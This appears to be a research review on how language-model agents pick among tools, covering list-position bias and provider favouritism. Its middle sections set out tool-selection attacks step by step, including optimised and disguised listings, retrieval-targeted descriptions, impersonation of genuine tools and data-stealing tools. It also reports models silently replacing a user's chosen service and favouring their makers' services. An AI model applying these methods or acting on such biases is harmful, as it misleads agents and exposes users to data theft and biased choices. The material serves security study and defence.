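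A task requirement usually overrode these preferences. Li and colleagues offered two email tools, only one of which had a `cc` field. When the user asked to copy someone in, all five models chose the right tool every time, even when it was listed second. But when that tool also named its recipient field `recipient_id`, three of the models chose it in only 53% to 67% of trials. In the rest, they chose the other tool, which could not copy anyone in.

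When two email tools differed in all four parts at once, the parameter schema still had the largest coefficient for four of the five models, while for Qwen the description mattered slightly more. This doesn't show whether the schema generally matters more than a description's wording, because the descriptions Li and colleagues tested contained explanations but no praise.

Wang also tested GPT-5.4 mini, which allows a rough comparison. Wang estimates that all four kinds of praise together multiplied the model's odds of choosing a tool by about 10, which is a β of 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) on the conditional logit scale. The model's coefficient for the email schema, when all four parts varied, was 3.92. Renaming the inputs therefore probably mattered more than heavy praise, and heavy praise more than a fuller description (1.37 for the email task with three tools). However, the tasks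 differed, and Wang's figure averages over both list orders, which tends to understate an effect.

### When rival providers edit their listings too

Most of these trials compared a tool with an edited listing to one with a plain listing, but in a real registry, competitors can copy the edits that work. Wang models the likely outcome as a small game in which the agent chooses each tool in proportion to its appeal, and praise multiplies a tool's appeal by κ.

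If two providers offer equivalent tools and both add praise, each gets half the calls. A provider that then drops its praise is left with a share of 1/(κ + 1), where κ is how many times as often the agent picks the praised tool as the unpraised one. Wang puts κ at about 23 for nano, which would make that share roughly 4%. Adding praise is therefore worthwhile as long as it costs less than (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) of the income from half the calls, which is 92% for nano and 82% for mini, whose κ is about 10. Writing a few flattering words costs almost nothing, so both providers would do it. Neither would get more calls than before, and the praise would not help the agent identify the better tool.

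Li and colleagues found that the appeal of a fuller description for an email tool depended on how many rivals also had one, whereas the model assumes that an edit's appeal stays the same. GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Pro favoured a fuller description when one tool in three had it, but showed no clear preference when two in three did. Gemini 3.5 Flash's preference reversed. Its coefficient was 3.50 when one tool had the fuller description, which corresponds to about 94% of calls for that tool. When two tools had it, the coefficient was −1.83, which corresponds to about 76% of calls for the one tool with a brief description. Gemini seems to have favoured whichever description differed from the other two.

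Nobody has tested whether praise works in the same way. If it does, the advantage of copying one's rivals would be smaller than Wang's model suggests, and a plain listing might even stand out among boastful ones. A single coefficient averaged over different mixes of tools can also hide two opposite preferences. For example, Gemini's overall figure for this edit was 0.55, which looks like a mild preference for longer descriptions.

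### Place in the list

A tool can also gain or lose most of its calls when its position in the list changes, even if its listing stays the same. When Wang gave nano and mini two tools with identical descriptions, a tool's selection rate was about 72 points higher in first place than in second, or roughly 86% to 14%. In the experiments by Faghih and colleagues, the rates were 80.2% in first place and 13.6% in second. In Li and colleagues' tests, all five models chose the first of two tools for placing orders in 92% to 100% of trials when only a name differed.

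Blankenstein and colleagues saw the same tendency in the seven models they tested, which either kept choosing one provider or favoured tools near the top of the list. An application that always lists its tools in the same order could therefore send nearly all its weather requests to one service, even if no one intended it.

The direction of the bias is less predictable. In Wang's exploratory trials, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first of two neutral listings only 21% of the time. Li and colleagues found the reverse with the same model, which chose the first of two order-placing tools every time when they differed only in a name or the description. Wang forced the model to call a tool and set the temperature to 0, the least random setting, whereas Li and colleagues let it decide whether to call one and kept the default settings. The listings also differed. Any of these differences could explain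 the conflicting results, and neither study was designed to test which one does.

The preference for a position can reverse within one set of trials. Nano favoured the tool listed first when the tools were equivalent, but favoured the one listed second by 71 points when one listing combined praise with a numeric limit that was too small. When one tool had the wrong coverage, order made no difference because nano always chose the other. Position seems to matter most when the listings give the model little else to choose by, or when the model doesn't use the information they give.

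A strong enough edit can outweigh a bad position in the list. Nano chose a tool with all four kinds of praise 98% of the time when it was listed second. When both tools were plain, it chose the first one 76% of the time. For mini, the figures were 82% and 86%, too close to show which effect was larger. Wang made this comparison after seeing the data. In an exploratory test with five tools, DeepSeek-V3, o4-mini and GPT-5.4-mini chose the one with sales copy in every trial, regardless of its position. Claude chose it 47% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

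Longer lists don't appear to remove the bias toward early options. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models chose from up to 160 options in tasks that did not involve tools, and their answers clustered near the start of the list. The pattern remained when the researchers reversed the numbering, so the models were responding to an option's position rather than its number.

Some evidence suggests that position bias shrinks as models grow, but it comes from exam questions. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the two largest models it covers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.2, gave much more stable results than smaller ones when the position of the correct answer changed in a multiple-choice test. But when Li and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Pro and three other models three tools for creating an issue that differed only in their names, the models chose the first tool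 in 79% to 96% of trials. A better model is more likely to know the correct answer to an exam question, but greater ability may not help it choose among equivalent tools, since none of them is the correct choice.

Reasoning might reduce order bias. On the exam questions, adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt significantly reduced the bias in almost every model. Li and colleagues kept reasoning off or at its minimum, so their figures may overstate how much order matters to an agent that reasons before it calls a tool. But in Wang's exploratory tool-choice trials, the reasoning model o4-mini chose the first of two neutral listings far more often than the second, by a margin of 73 points.

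## How do attackers get their own tool chosen?

An attacker can rewrite their tool's listing until agents prefer it, or copy the listing of the tool the user meant to use. Either way, the attacker only needs to be able to publish a tool, and can have a language model write and test many versions of the listing automatically.

### What attackers control, know and want

In these studies, the attacker controls its tool's name and description, and often the parameter schema, but not the model, the user's request or rival listings. It can't directly control list position either, but may influence it. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, note that applications typically display servers alphabetically or in the order of the user's configuration file. If the model also receives tools in alphabetical order, a provider could get its tools listed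 first by choosing a server name that sorts early.

The agent must also be able to call the attacker's tool. An attacker can publish a server in an open registry and wait for people to install it, or take over one they already use. Li and Gao studied 67,057 servers in six registries and found weaknesses that allow takeovers. For example, setup instructions on one registry could expose a server owner's access token, which would let an attacker change the server's listings.

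Rival tools' listings are often public, and a marketplace may tell providers how often agents call each tool. An attacker without these figures can build a stand-in agent, test listings on it, and hope the results carry over to other agents.

Some attackers want traffic that earns them money, and their tools may work well. Others want the agent to run a malicious tool that steals data or does other harm. Such a tool should still return a normal answer so that the user doesn't become suspicious.

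### ToolTweak

*ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) automates the search for a listing that agents will choose. In the paper's threat model, the attacker is a legitimate provider in an online marketplace who can change their tool's name and description but not its parameter schema. They can see all the rival listings, some sample user requests and their own usage figures.

The method uses one model as the agent and another as the attacker, which writes the listings. Each round has four steps:

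1. Place the tool's current listing among its rivals' listings and give the agent a set of user requests, one at a time.
2. Calculate the tool's selection rate.
3. Add the listing and its selection rate to a history of earlier attempts.
4. Give the attacker model this history and the rival listings, and have it write a new name and description.

After ten rounds, the attacker keeps the listing with the highest selection rate. The first round measures the original listing, so the attacker tests nine rewrites.

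The attacker's objective is to find the name and description that make the agent most likely to call its tool, added up over all the requests:

t* = argmax_t Σ_{q∈Q} P(agent calls t | s, T ∪ {t}, q)

Q is the set of user requests, T is the set of rival tools, s is the agent's system prompt, and t is the attacker's tool with a candidate name and description. The attacker usually can't read the agent's selection probabilities directly, so it estimates them by counting calls. If the agent calls t for 20 of 100 requests, the estimated rate is 20%, and the attacker model tries to raise it.

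Sneh and colleagues tested ten kinds of task, such as weather forecasts and email validation, with five suitable tools for each. They shuffled the list to control for position bias. In the main experiment, the same model played both the agent and the attacker. The table shows average selection rates in per cent. The last column is for a much simpler attack, which adds the same few persuasive sentences to every description.

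| Model | Original listing | ToolTweak | Fixed persuasive text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20.2 | 81.6 | 68.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 19.0 | 73.6 | 76.4 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 19.9 | 50.7 | 89.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 18.9 | 48.7 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.9 | 45.9 | 61.3 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 19.8 | 34.0 | 38.1 |

On DeepSeek, the attack left each of the four rival tools with less than 5% of the calls on average. But the fixed text did better than ToolTweak on the other five models, and averaged 65% across all six, compared with 56% for ToolTweak. The comparison is slightly biased towards ToolTweak, because its score is the best of ten measurements, some of which will be high by luck. Sneh and colleagues adapted the fixed text from hand-written edits by Faghih and colleagues. It combined an assertive sentence with claims that the tool was maintained, popular and trusted by OpenAI.

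Repeated optimisation therefore improved little on a few stock sentences. On every model except Llama 3.1, ToolTweak's first rewrite produced a large gain and later rounds added less, though they still contributed up to 20 percentage points on DeepSeek.

Information about user requests and rival listings helped more. Without it, when the attacker model had only usage figures, its selection rate on DeepSeek fell from 81.6% to about 60%. That is below the 68.7% for the fixed text, which requires no such information. However, ToolTweak's listings kept more of their effect than the fixed text did when the agent paraphrased all descriptions before choosing.

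The attacker model's skill may explain part of ToolTweak's weakness. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B are small, older models, and the listings they wrote generally worked less well on other agents than listings by newer models. But the agent mattered more than the attacker. DeepSeek chose the attacker's tool about 60% of the time on average, whichever model wrote the listing, while Gemini and Llama typically chose it 20% to 40% of the time.

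ToolTweak also changes the tool's name, which can affect selection more than the experiments with ordinary names suggested. In a side test, Sneh and colleagues offered models two tools that were identical except that one name ended in 1 and the other in 2. Averaged over both list orders, Qwen2.5-7B chose the tool ending in 1 in 72.6% of trials and Llama 3.2-3B in 65.6%, possibly because the digit looked like a ranking.

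### Three attacks with different aims

Three other attacks from 2025 differ in what the attacker needs to know and what the attacker wants. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced ToolHijacker, which has to get a tool past the search step in large collections as well as get it chosen. *MPMA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the one behind *MCPTox*) studied providers who want paid traffic. *Attractive Metadata Attack* (Mo, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied tools that steal personal data.

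| Attack | What the attacker needs | Aim | How often agents called the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolHijacker (Shi and colleagues) | A stand-in agent and invented requests, but no access to the real agent | Getting a malicious tool found and chosen | 78% to nearly 100%, depending on model and tool collection |
| MPMA (Wang and colleagues) | Only its own listing | Revenue | 100% in most settings with a blunt boast; 22% to 92%, depending on model, with disguised advertising |
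| Attractive Metadata Attack (Mo and colleagues) | Example tools and requests, ideally from the agent's own field | Stealing data | 81% to 96% with knowledge of the agent's field; 23% to 83% without |

The rates are not directly comparable because the tests used different models, competing tools and rules. For example, ToolHijacker's test prompt instructed the model to choose exactly one tool, so choosing none was not an option.

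When an application searches thousands of tools, a persuasive description has no effect unless the search returns the tool. ToolHijacker therefore builds the description in two parts. The first is for the search system, which converts requests and descriptions into lists of numbers and returns the tools whose numbers are closest to the request's. The attacker has a language model turn a few likely requests into a description of what the tool does, so that the description's numbers are close to those of similar requests from real users.

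The second part is for the model that makes the final choice. A language model writes variations, the stand-in agent chooses among tools, and the attacker keeps the variations that win most often and repeats the process. (The figures here are for this version. Another version, which uses the internal gradients of open models to change individual words, did about as well.)

In a test of GPT-4o on one task, the search always returned the attacker's tool when the description had both parts, and the model chose it 99% of the time. With only the first part, the search still always returned the tool, but GPT-4o chose it 5% of the time. With only the second part, the search returned the tool for 65% of requests and GPT-4o chose it for 63%, or almost every time the search returned it. In a collection of 9,650 genuine tools, the search returned the attacker's single tool for 95% of requests.

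Shi and colleagues also tried hand-written commands, which got the attacker's tool chosen for at most 32% of requests on GPT-4o. They say this is mainly because the search rarely returned the commands, whose text was unrelated to the request. That makes the comparison somewhat unfair to simple attacks, since an attacker could easily put an ordinary description of the tool before the command. All eight models they attacked date from 2024 or earlier.

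When search isn't an obstacle, one boast in a tool's description can be enough to get it chosen. In MPMA, Wang and colleagues connected the coding assistant Cline to six servers that did the same job and added a boast to the start of one tool's description. Agents chose that tool every time in almost all combinations of eight services and five models.

Users and registry reviewers can easily notice a blunt boast. For their second method, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the description in one of four advertising styles, produce variations, and keep those that looked least suspicious. This process doesn't measure whether agents choose the tool. Language models acting as reviewers flagged at most 5% of the resulting descriptions as suspicious, compared with 37.5% of the boasts and 10% of the original descriptions. When a description posed as an expert recommendation, four of the models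 still chose the tool for 95% to 100% of requests, but GPT-4o was an exception and chose it for 22.5%.

These percentages are less precise than they look. Each combination had only ten requests, and many results were exactly 0% or 100%, which suggests that a model often kept choosing the same server. Wang and colleagues also assumed that an unedited tool would get one sixth of the calls, but position bias makes that doubtful.

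In one small test, six of eight time-telling servers used a boast or disguised advertising, and two kept plain descriptions. DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose a plain one every time, and their generated explanations cited a preference for the more straightforward tool. GPT-4o and Qwen3 still chose manipulated ones. So a plain description can stand out to some models when most others are promotional, but this test covered only one service.

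The financial stakes are uncertain. Wang and colleagues estimate that a dishonest web-search provider could gain about $248,000 a year, but their calculation contains an error. Its largest item is $310,250 in yearly revenue for one search service. They assume 170,000 installations, with 1% of users each paying for ten calls a day at $5 per thousand calls, which comes to only about $31,000 a year.

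Mo and colleagues gave agents a made-up user profile with 11 personal details, such as a name and phone number, and told them not to disclose any of it. When the attacker knew the agent's field and its usual tools, the agents called the attacker's tool in 81% to 96% of cases and passed on the private data almost every time. They also completed the user's task in at least 86% of cases, so the user would often have no reason to suspect a problem.

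In *Advertising to Agents*, by contrast, tools that asked for unnecessary personal data gained little from praise. The user requests in that paper ruled out any need for such data. The two studies also used different models, and Mo and colleagues let the attacker design the parameter schema, which can make private details look like inputs the task needs.

### When optimisation pays off

Like ToolTweak, the Attractive Metadata Attack tests listings over several rounds. It scores each new listing by its selection rate p and by how much it improves on the listing it came from:

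V = p + λ(p − p_parent)

The constant λ sets how much the improvement counts. If λ is 0.5, a listing that has just risen from 10% to 40% scores 0.55 and beats one that has stayed at 45%. New listings that show promise therefore stay under consideration even if they aren't yet the best.

A language model that knew the agent's field reached 72% to 90% with a listing written in one attempt, without this search. The search added only 4 to 12 percentage points. Without knowledge of the field, the optimised listing's rate fell from 81% to 23% on GPT-4o-mini, but only from 96% to 83% on Gemma 3.

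A more recent attack gained much more from optimisation. In *Spoofing the Toolbox*, Dai, Sun and Tao (2026) wanted descriptions that would lead agents to choose a tool without seeming suspicious to people or being flagged by scanners. They optimised the descriptions against a stand-in agent, scoring each one on whether the agent chose the tool and on how natural the text was, measured by how easily a small language model could predict it.

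A basic version that only gave this feedback to the model writing the descriptions succeeded 40% of the time. The full method also shows that model examples of successful and failed descriptions, adjusts how much to change at each step, and returns to earlier attempts when progress stalls. It averaged 83.2% across its tests and reached 92.1% on GPT-5, which was not used in the optimisation. When Dai and colleagues retested MPMA's disguised advertising, its best result was 51.1%.

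Optimisation therefore seems to help most when the text has to look innocent to a registry's reviewers or a cautious user. If nobody checks the listings, a crude boast or a few assertive sentences can work about as well.

### Posing as another provider's tool

An attacker can also impersonate a competing tool. When the attacker's tool was stuck at a 0% selection rate in one ToolTweak run, Gemini, the attacker model, gave it the exact name of a popular competitor. The test system rejected the duplicate name, but MCP doesn't require names to be unique across servers.

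*When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) treats impersonation as a separate attack from exaggerating a tool's usefulness, because an impostor can intercept requests meant for a trusted server. *ETDI* (2025) argues that if an attacker copies a tool's name, description and schema in full, it is virtually impossible for a user or a model to tell the copy from the original.

Anbiaee and colleagues tested which parts of a tool an impostor has to copy. They call it tool-provider misbinding when a request intended for one provider goes to another's tool. A genuine server offered a tool that fetches a dataset and stores it, and an attacker's server offered one alternative. The alternative's name was either identical to the original's or unrelated. Its description was unrelated, copied, or similar to the original with added claims of official approval and security. Its schema accepted either the inputs the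 task needed or unrelated ones.

That made 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 conditions. Each of five models had 50 trials per condition, with ten wordings of the request each repeated five times. The table shows six of the conditions. The first figure is the percentage of trials in which the model chose the attacker's tool, and the second is the percentage in which it asked the user which one to use. In the remaining trials, it chose the genuine tool.

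| What matches the genuine tool | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3.7 Max | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 2 / 0 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 20 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Name and description | 0 / 0 | 0 / 22 | 0 / 46 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Name and schema | 12 / 0 | 0 / 22 | 60 / 22 | 40 / 0 | 28 / 0 |
| Description and schema | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 22 / 0 |
| Name, description and schema | 100 / 0 | 6 / 94 | 84 / 16 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
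| Schema, plus a description with claims of approval | 4 / 0 | 0 / 22 | 42 / 56 | 20 / 0 | 50 / 0 |

Copying the name alone almost never worked. When all three parts were in place, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.7 Max and DeepSeek V3 chose the impostor every time, even though half of the request wordings stressed the trusted destination or the intended provider.

An exact copy gives a model no reason to prefer the impostor, so a model that was guessing would choose it about half the time. Something besides the copied text probably led to the 100% figures. List position is an obvious candidate, but Anbiaee and colleagues do not report the tool order. The experiment shows that these models couldn't recognise the genuine provider, but it doesn't establish that models usually choose a copy over the original.

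The schema made the largest difference. When the impostor had a copied name and description, no model chose it if its inputs were unrelated to the task, but models chose it 78% of the time on average if the inputs fit. Avoiding tools with unrelated inputs is sensible but offers little protection, because an attacker can copy a schema as easily as a name.

An unrelated name made the attacker's tool much less likely to be chosen. When everything else matched, four of the models never chose it. Li and colleagues had found that tool names rarely mattered, but all the names in their experiments suited the task. A description with claims of official approval partly made up for the wrong name, as the last row shows. How often GPT-5.4 chose the tool depended heavily on which unrelated name it had. The rate was 4% with the name in the main experiment but averaged about 25% across five others.

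*MCPSecBench* (2025) reports a much higher success rate for imitated names. Three MCP applications always chose the malicious tool when its name was nearly identical to a genuine tool's. This may be because the malicious tool also looked capable of doing the job, whereas the name-only impostor tested by Anbiaee and colleagues had an unrelated description and unsuitable inputs.

An attacker can also add several tools to the list at once. Anbiaee and colleagues tested this using tools with a shared or very similar name, a suitable schema and an unrelated description. When the number of attacker's tools rose from one to ten, Qwen3.7 Max went from choosing one of them 40% of the time to 100%, while DeepSeek V3 went from 28% to 0%. The effect is therefore hard to predict, and the test covered only one dataset task.

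Claude Sonnet 5 was the most cautious model. It asked the user in 94% of trials with a full copy and chose the impostor in 6%. When the copied description also included claims of official approval, it chose the impostor in 26%. Asking prevents a silent mistake, but the user can answer correctly only if the application shows who runs each tool, since the names and descriptions may be identical.

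## Which providers do models favour when nobody has tampered with the listings?

When several tools can do the same job, models call some far more often than others, and models from different companies mostly favour the same ones. The most direct evidence comes from the *BiasBusters* experiments, which began with listings as their providers had written them. Studies of generated code and web search find similar skews and provide more detail on which companies benefit.

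### Ten groups of interchangeable tools

Blankenstein and colleagues sorted real listings from RapidAPI, an online marketplace for software services, into ten groups of five tools that did the same job, such as weather forecasting, translation or geocoding (turning an address into map coordinates). For each group, GPT-4 wrote 100 requests that any of the five tools could answer, and the researchers removed by hand any that favoured one provider. They gave each model every request five times, rotating the order of the tools, so each model made 500 choices per group.

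The score, δ, is the share of calls that would have to move to other tools to make the split even. A model with no preference would score about 0.04 by chance over 500 independent choices.

The researchers calculated δ once for the tools and once for the positions in the list. Every tool appeared once in each position, so the two scores measure different preferences. A model that always chose the same tool would score 0.8 for tools and 0 for positions. These scores would be reversed for a model that always chose whichever tool was listed first. The combined score is the average of the two, so both models would get 0.4.

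| Model | δ for tools | δ for positions | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 | 0.377 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 | 0.377 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 | 0.347 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 | 0.335 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 | 0.334 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 | 0.328 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 | 0.249 |

Most of the combined scores are not far below 0.4, the score a model with a completely fixed habit would get. Position mattered more in groups where no tool stood out. An application can even out the effect of position by shuffling the list, but shuffling won't remove a preference for a particular tool.

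The groups differ widely, which the averages don't show. For geocoding, every model concentrated its calls on a single tool, and some tools got ten times as many calls as others. Calls were spread much more evenly among tools that identify a text's language.

GPT-4.1 mini, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen3 tended to favour and neglect the same tools. GPT-3.5 and ToolLLaMA, a small model trained specifically to use tools, agreed less with the rest. Because most of the models agree, a tool that one of them neglects is unlikely to get enough extra calls from the others to compensate.

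The favourites are not fixed, however. When Blankenstein and colleagues reworded the system prompt, GPT-3.5's shares shifted drastically in some groups, though they remained uneven. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2, which makes output more random, had less effect and lowered the model's combined bias score only from about 0.35 to 0.29. Among the Qwen3 models, larger ones were less biased than smaller ones.

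### What the favourites have in common

Blankenstein and colleagues also tried to predict each tool's selection rate from seven features. Two measured how similar the tool's descriptions were to the users' requests. The others were the tool's age, the length of its name and description, its number of parameters, how easy its text was to read, and how many positive words the text contained.

The similarity between a function's description and the request was the best predictor of how often models selected it, but not a strong one. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation was 0.41 for Qwen3, 0.33 for Gemini and 0.11 for GPT-4.1 mini, the last too weak to distinguish from zero. Similarity between the request and the description of the whole service had no statistically significant correlation with any of the three models' choices.

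Positive words correlated only weakly with how often models chose a tool, at about 0.1. Wang got 43-point gains by adding praise and keeping the rest of the listing the same, whereas real listings differ in many ways at once. With only 50 tools, a modest effect is too hard to detect among those differences.

A linear regression on all seven features explained from 14% (GPT-4.1 mini) to 39% (ToolLLaMA) of the variation in selection rates. These figures overstate how much the features matter, because with only 50 tools, seven columns of random numbers would explain about 14% on average. The features may therefore explain none of the variation for GPT-4.1 mini. Random forests, a more flexible method, often did worse than guessing the same rate for every tool.

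Most of the models' preference for certain tools is therefore unexplained. The models may have learned to prefer some providers, but details of the listing that the researchers didn't measure could also contribute. For example, when Li and colleagues renamed an email tool's `to` field as `recipient_id`, the tool lost nearly all its calls, and none of the seven features would capture that effect.

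### Choosing a service from memory

When a model writes a program that needs an outside service, it often has to choose one without a listing in the prompt. No provider can then have steered the choice with a well-written description, so any skew must come from the model's training or the wording of the request.

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, tested this with 30 kinds of programming task, such as speech recognition and cloud hosting. They used seven models, all now old, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. They measured concentration with the Gini index, which economists use for income inequality:

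G = Σᵢ (2i − n − 1)·xᵢ / (n · Σᵢ xᵢ)

Here n is the number of providers, and xᵢ is how often the model used provider i, with providers ordered from least to most used. The index is 0 when all providers have equal shares and approaches 1 when one of many providers gets everything. For example, if five providers had shares of 60, 20, 10, 10 and 0%, the index would be 0.52.

The median index across models and tasks was 0.80. For speech recognition the average was 0.91, and nearly 79% of the programs used Google's services. DeepSeek-V2.5 used Google for that task 98.6% of the time. The index somewhat exaggerates the problem because n includes every provider that any of the models used for a task, so a few obscure services that hardly anyone would choose are enough to raise it.

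Google was also the favourite in more tasks than any other provider, partly because it offers a service for 28 of the 30. In the 15 tasks where Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer a service, most models favoured Amazon. Only Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B favoured Google more often than Amazon, and models rarely favoured Microsoft.

Models sometimes replaced a service that the user had already chosen. One of the researchers had asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to debug a program that used Dragonfly, an open-source speech library, and the model rewrote the program to use a paid Google service. In the main experiment, models switched providers in 11,582 of about 571,000 answers, or 2%. In a separate test, 87% of human participants did not notice such a switch and would have accepted the code.

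Favouritism probably doesn't fully explain these switches. Most occurred when the model was debugging a program or translating it from Python into Java, and a Python library may have no Java version. The replacements also came from many providers, with Google the most common at only 14.9%, and the pattern did not match the providers the models favoured when writing programs from scratch.

### Do models favour their own makers' services?

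Gemini's preference for Google suggests that a model might favour the company that built it. A high share for that company isn't enough to show this, because a popular service will appear often in any model's code. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a control group. Its benchmark, VIBench, tests ten models tied to a company that sells the services in question and three with no such tie: DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 3 and Grok-4.1 Fast. The benchmark has 20 scenarios, such as storing files or sending messages between programs, each with suitable services from several companies.

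For each scenario s, the researchers subtracted the controls' use of a company's services from that of the company's own model, then took a weighted average:

excess = Σₛ wₛ · (pₛ − cₛ)

pₛ is the model's share for its own company, cₛ is the controls' average share for the same company, and wₛ is the fraction of the model's outputs that belong to the scenario. In the table, the first two columns of figures are percentages and the last two are percentage points. "Direct" means that the model wrote the code in a single answer, and "agentic" means that it worked in several steps to build a ten-file project. Some differences are off by 0.1 because of rounding.

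| Model and company | Model's share, direct | Controls' share, direct | Excess, direct | Excess, agentic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 47.0 | 28.2 | +18.8 | +39.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 23.8 | 28.2 | −4.5 | +16.3 |
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | 37.9 | 25.7 | +12.2 | +30.8 |
| Nova-2 Lite (Amazon) | 11.8 | 25.7 | −13.8 | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 Mini (OpenAI/Microsoft) | 35.1 | 27.2 | +7.9 | +18.2 |
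| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI/Microsoft) | 27.7 | 27.2 | +0.5 | +6.9 |
| Granite 4.0 H Small (IBM) | 3.2 | 0.2 | +2.9 | +2.4 |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny (IBM) | 2.8 | 0.2 | +2.6 | not tested |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash (Alibaba) | 3.3 | 0.3 | +3.1 | not tested |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus (Alibaba) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 | +3.3 |

Detecting favouritism requires comparing a model with controls that have no tie to the provider. GPT-5.4 used OpenAI and Microsoft services more than any other company's, but the controls used them almost as often, so this is weak evidence of favouritism. IBM's Granite 4.0 H Small used Google in 41.7% of its programs and IBM in only 3.2%, but the controls almost never used IBM, so even this low rate suggests some favouritism.

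In direct generation, six of the ten models used their own company's services significantly more than the controls did. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Nova-2 Lite used theirs significantly less. Two models from the same company can also differ widely.

The control group had only three models, and their results varied. Mistral used Google's services in 33.7% of its programs, while Grok used them in only 18.9%. If Grok had been the only control, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have appeared to favour Google by about 5 percentage points. The larger results are more reliable, because Gemini 2.5 Flash, Nova Pro and GPT-5.4 Mini all used their own company's services more than any of the three controls did.

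All seven models tested on agentic work had a positive excess, and for all but Granite it was larger than in direct generation. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google for the first of a project's related files in 75.6% of runs, so a sensible preference for keeping to one provider across those files can't account for its result. Part of the apparent increase comes from the mix of prompts, because some of the direct prompts listed the available services, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had no significant excess with those. With a plain request, its excess rose much less, from 30.9 points in direct generation to 39.3 in agentic work.

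The prompts that list services are the closest to an agent choosing among tools. In agentic work they did not remove the preference, and Gemini 2.5 Flash still had an excess of 39.1 points. But a company's position on the list, and whether it was listed at all, also had a large effect. In another test, Catal and colleagues moved the model's own company around the list and pooled the results for four models. The models used that company's services 67.3% of the time when it came first, 30.2% when it came last, and 0.7% when it was left out, even though the prompt allowed unlisted services.

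Each project also included four files for unrelated jobs, such as translating a message or checking it for unsafe content. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had used Google in the first file, Google's services made up 90.3% of its choices in these later files. Catal and colleagues suggest this could lead to vendor lock-in, where a customer finds it too costly to leave a provider. But the measure counts only projects that began with the model's own company, so it can't show whether the first choice caused the later ones or the model favours Google regardless.

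Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, and other models scored how favourable the answers were. On a scale where 0 means no partiality to the model's own maker and 1 means complete partiality, xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Alibaba's, Meta's and Google's models showed no significant partiality. The study measured partiality in writing, which need not match partiality in tool choice. For example, one of Google's Gemini models had the largest excess in VIBench, although the two studies tested different versions of Gemini.

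A model's preference for itself can also depend on which model it has been told it is. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked models to match names with positive and negative words. Models usually matched the positive words with their own names, but when the system prompt told GPT-4o that it was Gemini, it matched them with Gemini.

### When the favourite is the worse option

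A preference between equally good services does the user little harm. It matters more if a model favours a service that meets fewer of the user's needs. In *SOURCE PREFERENCE IN THE WILD*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens when agents search the web for products, hotels and research papers. They tested 12 models on 4,822 requests. The agent saw up to ten results at a time, each with a title, a short extract and a web address, and could select any number of them. An item's "source" was the website it came from.

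Different websites offer different items, so a raw selection rate would confuse preference for a site with preference for its items. The researchers had a language model check which of the user's requirements each result met, without seeing the site's name or address. They then paired results that met exactly the same requirements but came from different sites. They also rotated each list so that every result appeared once in every position, and compared paired results only when they had held the same position.

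To turn these comparisons into one score per site, they used a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of rating competitors from pairwise contests. Each site s has a rating βₛ, and the average site has a rating of 0. When an item from site s meets an item from site t, the chances of the three possible outcomes are in these proportions:

only s chosen : only t chosen : tie = exp(βₛ) : exp(βₜ) : ν · exp((βₛ + βₜ)/2)

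A tie means that the agent selected both items or neither, and ν sets how common ties are. Suppose exp(βₛ) is 4, t is the average site and ν is 5. The proportions are then 4 : 1 : 10, so the agent chooses only the item from s in 27% of comparisons and only the item from t in 7%. The preference score for s is the difference, 20 percentage points.

All 12 models significantly preferred Walmart, with scores from 11 to 25 points. Ten preferred Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia. Song and colleagues looked at the four most common sites in each of the three fields, which gives 144 combinations of model and site. In 110 combinations, the model significantly preferred or avoided the site. The models mostly agreed on these sites too. Amazon and eBay were the only ones that some models preferred and another avoided.

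The researchers paired items that differed in one requirement and counted the cases in which the agent selected only one of the two. When the worse item came from a preferred site and the better one from an avoided site, the agent chose the worse item 68% of the time in the median case. When the sites were reversed, it did so 2% of the time. When the agent had no clear preference about either site, the figure was 19%.

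Agents' avoidance of some sites affected their choices more than their preference for others. They passed over a better item more often when it came from an avoided site and the worse one from a neutral site than when the better item came from a neutral site and the worse one from a preferred site. So a provider that models avoid could lose business even to neutral competitors.

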